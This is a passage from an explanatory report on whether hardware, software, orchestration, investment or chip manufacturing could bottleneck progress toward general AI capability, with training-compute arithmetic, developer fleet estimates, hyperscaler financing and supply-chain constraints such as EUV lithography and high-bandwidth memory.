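# Hardware, software and orchestration in advanced AI: which bottlenecks could delay general capability

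## What do hardware, software and orchestration each contribute?

Advanced AI systems are neural networks, which use very large collections of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers produce them by doing an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialised chips, and each use of the finished model requires more arithmetic. Progress therefore depends on chips, electricity, software that keeps the chips in use, and methods that determine how much ability a given amount of arithmetic produces. Forecasters, chipmakers and AI companies disagree about whether a shortage of any of these could delay general capability, meaning the ability to do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people.

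The division into hardware, software and orchestration comes from *The road to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 briefing on AI with general capability, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). MIT Technology Review Insights, the custom publishing division of the magazine *MIT Technology Review*, published the briefing, and the chip designer Arm sponsored it. Hardware means the chips and the data centres around them, and software means the programs that let a model use those chips well. Orchestration has a looser meaning. In the briefing it mostly means dividing work among different types of processor, but AI developers also use it for coordinating thousands of chips in one training run, or many running models on one task.

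### What the chips do

An accelerator is a chip whose circuits mainly do the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Each layer of a network multiplies a list of numbers by a large grid of parameters and passes the result to the next layer. Most of the individual multiplications within a layer are independent, so thousands of small circuits can do them at once. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in every computer, handles long sequences of varied instructions well but is slow at this kind of bulk arithmetic. The main accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

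A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is the number it performs each second, written FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, reaches about 10^15 FLOP/s. Analysts measure computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", each with the same peak speed as one H100. Peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives a rough rule that halving the precision doubles the speed. A FLOP/s figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number format. Epoch AI also puts the power draw of one chip at around 1,000 watts, about the same as a microwave oven. The most expensive component is the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor to feed it data quickly.

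Developers use these chips in three main ways. The first is pretraining, in which the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each one from those before it. The software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. This takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the correction. A model that uses a trillion parameters on each token and trains on 50 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

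Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts tasks such as mathematical or programming problems, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts rather than learning from them.

Inference means running the finished model, whose parameters no longer change. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch parameters from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Inference capacity can therefore grow at a different rate from arithmetic capacity. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold over the same period.

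Pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference and the experiments researchers run before committing to a design all compete for the same chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and likely more, at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000. Such a run would probably have occupied about half of the company's chips for three months. Josh You called that "pretty irresponsible", given that OpenAI needed the chips to serve its users and run experiments. A company can therefore own enough hardware for a giant training run and still have good reason not to do one.

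### What the software and the orchestration do

Researchers describe a model in mathematics. Training software translates that description into instructions for a particular chip, sets the number formats, and splits the model and its data across many chips when neither fits on one. Better software raises utilisation, the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that goes into arithmetic the model needs. Even good training runs fall well short of 100%, because chips sit idle while they wait for data or for other chips.

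Cluster orchestration, the software one level up, assigns jobs to chips, moves data between them, saves copies of the partly trained model and restarts the work when a part fails. In a training run on 100,000 chips, each chip regularly needs results from the others, so one broken chip can stall many healthy ones.

Agent orchestration builds on models that already work. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Orchestration software divides a task among several agents and combines their results. Sometimes a model divides the task itself. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's model of that name starting, commanding and evaluating subagents, including agents that run other models.

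The contribution of orchestration is clearest when the model stays fixed. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, compares the model's results in two "harnesses", the software that passes information between model and game. One harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other preserved its internal reasoning between requests and compressed long histories. At the same reasoning setting, and without new chips or retraining, the second harness raised the score from 54.8% to 99.9% and cut the cost from about $41,000 to $19,000. These games have clear outcomes, and messier work may gain less.

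The layers also constrain each other. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles. The entry had to run on four L4 GPUs (small, low-power cards) within twelve hours. Its model has 176 billion parameters, too many for these cards, so the design removes some of the model's sub-networks and stores others at three bits per number. Several agents write and test candidate programs in separate workspaces, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. The system scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. Frieder attributes this result to many complementary choices in design, inference and training, not to any single component.

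### The arithmetic of a training run

Training compute is the total FLOP spent on producing one model. It follows from four quantities:

**training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds**

Take 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, at 40% utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the product is

10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

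This calculation starts from the hardware and gives the same total as the pretraining example above. Hardware supplies the number of chips and their peak speed. Training software and cluster orchestration largely determine utilisation. The number of seconds depends on how long the developer is willing to wait and how reliable the cluster is.

More of one factor can make up for less of another. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data that Transformer cites. That is a quarter as many chips as in the example, each about a third as fast, running for roughly the same time. At the same utilisation, the run would have used about a twelfth of the compute, or some 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training runs, and notes that developers could respond to a limit on duration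 by using more chips.

Outsiders use the identity to estimate what companies do not disclose. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 246 million H100-hours, $490 million and about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. H100s running at peak speed for that many hours would perform 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP, so the two figures imply a utilisation of about 56%. That is rather high, and probably reflects rough inputs more than xAI's engineering, since the estimates rest largely on vague public statements from the company.

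The highest training-compute estimate as of December 2026 is for GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Our World in Data, which draws on Epoch AI's database. About half of the notable models in that database have no estimate, and many of those are the newest leading models. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives Epoch AI's margins of error. An estimate graded "confident" may be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, a "likely" one by a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one by a factor of 31. GPT-6 Astra's estimate is less than twice Grok 4's, so its apparent lead is within even the narrowest of these margins.

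Training compute leaves out how well a developer spends it. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance, and it improves as researchers find better network designs, data and training methods. Effective compute combines the two:

**effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date**

If a new method matches the old performance with a third of the compute, the gain is a factor of 3, and a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to one of 9 × 10^26 FLOP using the methods of the reference date. This measure is approximate, because the same improvement can help more on some tasks or at some scales than others. It is useful mainly because it expresses hardware and algorithmic improvements in the same units.

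### One figure, two readings

The MIT Technology Review Insights briefing includes the estimate that AGI could require more than "10^16 teraflops" of computing power. "Tera" means 10^12, so this is more than 10^28 floating-point operations, but the briefing does not specify whether that is a total or a rate per second.

A total of 10^28 FLOP is about twenty times the estimate for Grok 4 and about eleven times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. By the identity, 3.2 million H100s could do it in 90 days at 40% utilisation. That is a huge project, but the industry can plan for one of that scale.

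Interpreted as a rate, 10^28 FLOP/s would take ten trillion H100s running at full speed. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 16 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the third quarter of 2025, so AGI would need more than 600,000 times everything sold up to then, which is out of reach of any foreseeable industry. Interpreted as a total, 10^28 FLOP puts AGI a few steps beyond current practice. The phrase "computing power" suggests a rate, but only the total makes sense as a forecast about training.

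### What makes something a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage currently limits output most, so adding more of the others helps little. Doubling any one factor in the compute identity doubles the product, so the identity has no bottleneck in this sense. Bottlenecks arise in the physical inputs behind the factors, because most of these inputs cannot replace one another. A processor, for example, is useless without both memory and electricity. Epoch AI writes that chip production "scales only as fast as the slowest link".

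Relieving one bottleneck can expose another. For example, a hypothetical company owns 120,000 chips, each of which needs 2 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment, but its site has only 200 megawatts of power. It can run 100,000 chips, leaving 20,000 unused, so buying more would not help. If the company raises its power supply to 300 megawatts, enough for 150,000 chips, it can run all the chips it owns, and the number of chips becomes the bottleneck.

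Something similar happens more slowly across the whole industry, as buyers and investors put money into whatever is scarce until something else becomes scarcer. The inputs also differ in lead time, the time between deciding to build capacity and being able to use it, so supplies that matched last year may no longer match this year. Epoch AI judges that high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025. Because the scarcest input changes, a forecast that extends today's shortage for a decade is likely to be wrong about which input will be scarcest.

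### Mixed processors, or better ideas?

The MIT Technology Review Insights briefing mainly recommends heterogeneous computing, which uses CPUs, GPUs and specialised accelerators together and runs each job on the type of processor that suits it. Small models could run on phones and large ones in data centres. Programming tools would let developers write code once for many kinds of chip, and orchestration software would move work between the chips. Ian Bratt, a vice president at Arm, argues in the briefing that putting AI everywhere will take "a huge step function increase" in compute, and that the goal should therefore be energy efficiency.

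Arm has a commercial interest in the findings, since CPU designs are its core business. MIT Technology Review Insights states that it collected and reported them independently, but Arm's *What Does the Future Hold for Artificial General Intelligence?* describes the work as developed by the two organisations together. Arm has since begun selling its own processor, the "AGI CPU", and projects that it will bring in $15 billion in annual revenue within five years, according to eWeek's *‘A Defining Moment’*.

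The argument could still be right, and it is somewhat persuasive for inference. Agents open files, run programs and browse websites, and CPUs suit this general-purpose work better than GPUs. The argument is weaker for frontier training, because nearly all of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which accelerators already do. The briefing includes no measurement of how much compute or energy a mixture of processors would save.

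François Chollet, who co-created the ARC tests and co-founded the AI company Ndea, disagrees in the same document. He told the publisher, "I don't think compute is the bottleneck. The bottleneck is really ideas." He reasons that intelligence *is* efficiency, so the right ideas will by definition need little compute, and the chips now going into data centres will be used to run them. In the terms above, he expects the decisive gains to come from algorithmic efficiency rather than training compute.

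The evidence given alongside his remark is now out of date. At the time, language models without added reasoning scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2 and systems with it scored in single digits, while people could solve nearly every puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the results of 4 December 2026, four teams passed 85% on the private version of the test and the best reached 91.25%, compared with a winning score of 24.03% a year earlier. These results count against the view that AI is stuck on unfamiliar puzzles, but their bearing on the claim about ideas is less clear. Frieder's entry got its score with four small cards and a good deal of ingenuity, which is roughly what Chollet would predict, but it also started from a large pretrained model that someone else had paid to train.

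### What counts as general capability

Any forecast of when general capability will arrive depends on how the term is defined. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By that standard the date may already have passed. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. The title quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, closing a press briefing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed the same day. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the model impressive but expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks, with the best performance in fields where answers can be checked.

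ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, so it meets the efficiency requirement on those games. But no single set of games could show that a system can acquire any skill a human can.

An even stricter threshold is that unaided machines outperform people at every possible task. In a survey quoted by the MIT Technology Review Insights briefing, AI researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2047. They also gave at least a 50% chance of AI reaching several lesser milestones by 2028. Because the same researchers gave both estimates, the nineteen-year gap comes from the difference between the questions.

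The choice of definition also affects which shortage could matter. If the test is economically valuable work, a shortage of inference chips could limit AI's effect on the economy long after a model had passed. If the test is learning efficiency, extra chips would help only by leading to better methods, because a system that needed a thousand times as much practice as a person to learn a skill would fail however fast its hardware ran. If the test is "every possible task", it includes physical work, so a developer would need capable robots as well as data centres.

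## How fast is AI computing growing, and can investment sustain it?

AI computing is growing several-fold a year on every available measure, whether of the largest training runs, each leading developer's computing, the world's stock of chips or quarterly additions to that stock. These measures are not interchangeable, because a developer can do a larger training run without owning more chips, and can outgrow the rest of the industry by renting capacity that someone else was using.

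### Four growth rates

In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You puts growth in the compute used for the largest training runs at 4 to 5 times a year, and warns that data on closed models is thin after early 2025. The few estimates since then suggest slower growth. Record training compute did not quite double in the fourteen months between Grok 4 (July 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), whereas at 4 times a year it would have risen fivefold. Both estimates have wide margins of error, so this is only weak evidence of a slowdown.

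Among the leading developers, only OpenAI has disclosed its total capacity over time. Its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents, a 17-fold rise in two years. The latest estimates for all five leading developers are for December 2025:

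| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Spending is the best guide to growth in AI computing for 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

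The world's stock of AI chips is much larger than any of these fleets. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. New chips take time to install, so by You's estimate about 16 million were running if the delay is one quarter, and 12 million if it is two.

New capacity is growing more slowly than it did at the start of the boom. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when developers rushed to buy the new H100, the rate was about 6 times a year. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Single suppliers can still increase shipments very quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of Google's TPUs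 at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before and more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

The growth rate of annual additions eventually determines the growth rate of the total stock. If sales tripled the total to 20 million in 2025, they added about 13 million that year. If 2026 adds 2.5 times as many, or 33 million, the total will reach about 53 million, 2.7 times the level of a year before. This is an extrapolation, but it is consistent with the 2.6-fold annual growth in raw capacity that Li found. The leading developers' computing capacity is growing faster than the global supply, at 3 to 4 times a year or more.

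### How solid are these numbers?

Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it is specified to perform each second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. At 16-bit precision the H100 is half as fast, which is why its peak is also given as roughly 10^15 operations per second. World totals come from financial reports and company disclosures about chip sales. Epoch AI calls the specification an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from it.

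The OpenAI estimate, explained in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), starts from electricity instead. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100s. Small corrections raise OpenAI's reported 1.9 GW to 1.95 GW, which could run 1.34 million H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 2.36 million. OpenAI does not publish its mix of chips, so Epoch AI assumes the mix followed Nvidia's sales with a short delay and estimates the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s.

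A second method, which converts OpenAI's reported cloud bills into chips at market rental prices, gives 1.64 million for the end of 2025, close to the power method's estimate. But for the end of 2024 it gives 506,000, compared with the power method's 384,000. OpenAI's fleet therefore grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 by the power method and 3.2-fold by the cloud-bill method, so projections based on these rates depend on the method used. The lower rate is barely faster than the growth of the world's stock.

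The other developers' figures are rougher. Anthropic's rests on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which is hard to reconcile with the memo unless much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year or cost less. Google DeepMind's figure depends mainly on a judgement that it uses between a third and two-thirds of Google's AI chips. Epoch AI calls its equivalent judgement about Meta "vibe-sy". Cloud companies also use their own chips to sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and including or excluding those chips can change a developer's total by 10–25%.

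### Where a developer's compute goes

OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, $1.8 billion of this went to inference. The other $5 billion went to research and development, and Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. Final runs therefore accounted for around 7% of the company's compute spending. Two-thirds went to other research and development, including scaling experiments, generating synthetic training data and basic research.

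In 2025 the bill rose to $16.3 billion, split roughly evenly between research and inference. Epoch AI has not published a figure for final training runs in that year. It estimates that Anthropic spent a slightly larger share on research, with $4.1 billion going to research compute and $2.7 billion to inference in 2025.

Because final training runs took 7% of the total, OpenAI could have made one several times larger without more chips, if it had been willing to give up experiments. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's annual spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. The record for the largest training run can therefore stay flat while developers' total computing grows rapidly, which is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the gap between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra.

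### How long can the leaders outgrow everyone else?

The medians in the table above add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 38% of the 16 million that were probably running at the end of 2025. If chips take two quarters to install, the share is closer to half. The rest served smaller developers, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and systems mostly unrelated to language models, such as those that choose advertisements.

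You's May 2026 argument starts from this gap. A leading developer's compute can grow faster than chip production as long as the developer can keep taking a larger share of the industry's output. Once the leaders have most of the world's AI compute, theirs can grow only as fast as the total.

His example gives the top two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, a combined share of 20%. Their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, so their share grows by a factor of 4/3:

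**share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t***

The share would then be 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five. It would double about every 2.4 years and reach 100% after 5.6.

The date is sensitive to both growth rates. If the world's stock grows 2.5 times a year, in line with recent additions, and the two developers still quadruple theirs, they would need all of it after 3.4 years. If all five leading developers quadrupled theirs each year from a 38% share, they would reach that limit in about 3.3 years if the world's stock tripled annually, and in two years if it grew 2.5 times. In practice, the constraint should take hold earlier and more gradually than any of these dates suggest. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and are unlikely to give up the chips that support it.

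The market already shows some strain. The price of renting a GPU for an hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to You, who thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the likeliest cause. Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal moved capacity from one leading developer to another without a wait for new chips.

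Once the frontier's share of world production stops rising, 4-fold growth at the frontier requires 4-fold growth in world production. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending would have to rise by a factor of 4/1.3, or about 3.1, every year. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $3 trillion in 2028 and more than $9 trillion in 2029. You estimates that $1 trillion is almost 1% of world output, so $9 trillion would be about 9%. Compute additions in 2025 grew faster than a 30% gain in cost-effectiveness would explain, so spending may need to grow by a factor nearer 2.5 than 3 each year. Even so, You concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

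He claims that the 4-fold trend will end, probably around the close of the decade, but he does not expect progress to stop. Even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would still grow for years, newer chips would still be better, and researchers would keep learning from the compute they had.

### Do bigger projects take longer?

Renting existing chips takes days. New capacity takes longer, and in 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in an essay for Epoch AI that the wait grows with the size of the project. They estimated the lead time at each scale of investment by looking for whatever takes longest to arrange:

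| What a developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

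From the top of the table to the bottom, investment rises ten-thousandfold and lead time rises by four to five years, or roughly one year for every tenfold increase in investment. Because the returns on AI are uncertain, the argument goes, no investor will pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. Investors will pay for a smaller one, look at the results and then decide about the next. As lead times lengthen, they wait longer for results, and growth slows.

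Edelman and Ho apply this to OpenAI, whose stock of compute was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that pace it would pass $1 trillion around 2030. Allowing for lengthening lead times, they expect it to reach that level around 2035.

The delay reaches five years because the extra waits add up, even though $1 trillion is less than a hundred times $15 billion. Suppose that OpenAI expands 2.2-fold in each round, that a round used to take a year, and that each round begins only when the one before is running. Lead times grow by a year for each tenfold increase in cost, and a 2.2-fold increase is 0.34 of a factor of ten, so the extra wait is 0.34 years in the first round, 0.68 in the second, and so on. The company needs a little over five rounds, and the extra waits in the first five total 0.34 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), or about 5.1 years. If it instead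 starts each project while earlier ones are still under construction, the trillion-dollar cluster is late by only the extra lead time of the last project, which is under two years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether investors wait for each project to be running before they fund the next.

Edelman and Ho raise that doubt themselves. Better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's economic value before its release. Builders can also work faster. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and governments could pay to speed up construction. Edelman and Ho are also unsure how large the effect is. At one point they use eight months per factor of ten as their central figure and call four months plausible. In the calculation above, eight months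 would cut the delay to 3.4 years, and four months would cut it to 1.7. But they left out the time it takes to train enough construction workers, which could lengthen the delay.

So far, investment in compute has grown faster than the essay's argument implies. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025 and plans to spend $50 billion in 2026, a threefold rise, compared with 2.2-fold in the essay's baseline before any slowdown. Investors have not waited for results either. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. This is the overlapping pattern, in which a developer orders the next several rounds before the current one has paid off.

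The test is incomplete because no developer has reached the scales with the longest waits in the table. There are already signs of delay, however. Microsoft lowered its planned investment for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Anthropic has been renting short-term capacity until its own sites open, which costs much more than its long-term contracts. Developers have kept growing partly by renting capacity that other companies had already built. As the leaders' share of world compute rises, less of this capacity will be left to rent, so lead times should matter more towards 2030 than they have so far.

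### Who pays?

Most AI chips belong to the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had more than $210 billion of capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026), which also includes Oracle, projects that the total will exceed $1 trillion in 2027 if the current trend continues.

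These companies used to pay for expansion out of their earnings. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the five companies' capital spending was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%, and projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter. It did so that quarter, by $26 billion across four of the companies, even without Oracle, whose spending had overtaken its cash flow earlier. 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, puts the quarter's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) at −$33.5 billion for Amazon, −$9.1 billion for Alphabet (Google's parent company), −$2.1 billion for Meta and +$18.6 billion for Microsoft.

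Epoch AI's trends implied that Alphabet's capital spending would exceed its cash from operations in early 2027, and Meta's later that year. This happened sooner, partly because of incidental factors such as Alphabet's $5.2 billion European Union fine and the stock of TPUs it built up to sell. If both growth rates continue, cash from operations would cover 72% of capital spending one year after that point and only 52% after two years, and outside funding would have to cover the rest.

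For now they are willing to. The Decoder reports that Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon has sold bonds. All five companies remain profitable, because they spread the cost of a data centre over its working life in their accounts. S&P Global Ratings, cited by 王, expects a group of six hyperscalers, including SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029.

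AI developers have far less cash of their own, so lenders' willingness to finance them is a harder test of whether investment can sustain growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic paid for an expansion it announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at under $9 billion a year. It traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project as of August 2026, almost none of it lent to Anthropic itself. A company created to buy the chips borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys more than 1 GW of TPU systems and leases them for five years to Anthropic, whose payments service the debt. If Anthropic defaults, the lenders can recover money from the machines, and Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the loans. A similar arrangement finances five data centres with another $15.2 billion of debt, and Google backs the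 rent payments.

Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt, which Broadcom supports, but asked for 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without that support. These rates give some idea of how risky lenders consider Anthropic alone. The difference between them overstates the value of Broadcom's support, because the lenders of the $4.5 billion are also repaid last. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

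That seems right for the next year or so, but the case is weaker evidence about later years. Broadcom's guarantee covers 87% of the chip loans, so lenders were mostly judging an established supplier's credit. Broadcom and the lead investors want to extend the scheme to more than 20 GW by 2028. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt for a complete data centre, that would cost around $760 billion, fifteen times the debt in the case study. Guarantees on that scale would strain the guarantors' finances, and Google's parent company is now spending more cash than it earns.

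Repaying these loans ultimately depends on revenue, which has grown very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year to over $40 billion. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to September 2026, according to the filing that Nolan describes. But its quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. The company mainly blamed expensive short-term compute, though the quarter would have shown a profit without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

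The $895 billion of commitments looks less alarming when broken down by date. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports that about $70 billion falls due in the twelve months to September 2027, and about half the total by the end of 2030. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice what it owes in the first year. The total is also less certain than it looks, because about $214 billion is conditional on such things as regulatory approval and partners finding finance. Anthropic warns that some of its partners depend on outside lenders, and that tighter credit could delay or reduce their capacity, or raise its price.

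Credit tightened in the autumn. US interest rates rose late in the summer, and on 5 November 2026, after the Democrats won the midterm elections, investors sold AI shares heavily for a second day. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), a Reuters report written during trading, reported Nvidia down 9% and an index of chip companies down as much as 11.2%. The most exposed companies were the "neoclouds", smaller firms that borrow to build data centres and rent them out. CoreWeave and Nebius had lost at least half their value in a month, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record high. Falling share prices do not cancel chips already on order, and the hyperscalers can still borrow. But higher borrowing costs can stop a neocloud's project outright, which could affect OpenAI and Anthropic because both rent from CoreWeave.

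Investors also feared that the election would slow construction. UBS analysts estimated that pauses could put at risk around 30% of the data-centre capacity expected in the United States in 2028. About 72% of the world's AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the country, so losing that 30% would cut global additions by about 22% if none of the chips went elsewhere. With additions growing 2.5 times a year, that shortfall would delay the build-out by about three months.

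## What limits the supply of AI chips?

New AI computing capacity can keep growing 2.5-fold a year only if every stage of chip manufacture expands with it. In 2026 the factories that make the most advanced processors and those that make high-bandwidth memory are full, which holds back the other stages. Both kinds of factory take years to enlarge, however much buyers are willing to pay. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the expansion of AI computing.

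### From lithography machine to rack

Chipmakers build chips in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across, then cut the wafer into rectangular dies. For each layer, they coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and project a pattern onto it. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that produce it. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel said ASML makes about 70 of these machines a year, at $300–400 million each. He expects output to reach only a little over 100 a year by 2030.

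Patel founded SemiAnalysis, which sells research to the industry it describes and benefits from talk of shortages. When the interviewer asked how many gigawatts of computing Google would have by the end of 2027, Patel answered, "Buy my data." People who don't buy the firm's detailed models have to take many of its numbers on trust.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processor dies for nearly all leading AI chips. The newest designs use its N3 family of 3-nanometre processes. An N3 wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, 20 of them with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Patel says a new chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build, while a data centre takes less than a year. Edelman and Ho allowed four to five years for a leading-edge fab.

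SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. They also dominate the market for dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory in phones and computers. An HBM stack is a pile of DRAM dies with vertical wires running through it. Dan Kim of the analysis firm TechInsights told a seminar at South Korea's parliament in September 2026 that expanding a memory fab takes more than three years (박, 2026, *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다*).

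TSMC then joins processor and memory in a single package. In its CoWoS process (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which allows far denser connections than an ordinary package. New packaging plants need specially trained staff and complex equipment from many vendors, but packaging is much simpler than making the dies.

Finally, manufacturers mount the packages on circuit boards and assemble them into racks with general-purpose processors, network switches and cooling. There are few public estimates of how many racks they can build. Rack assembly also uses the scarce inputs, as Chiam, Xie and Wang explain in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, March 2026). In Nvidia's new Rubin racks, the general-purpose processors and the switches are also made on N3, and each of those processors comes with 1,536 gigabytes of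 ordinary DRAM, three times as much as its predecessor.

### How the shortage moved

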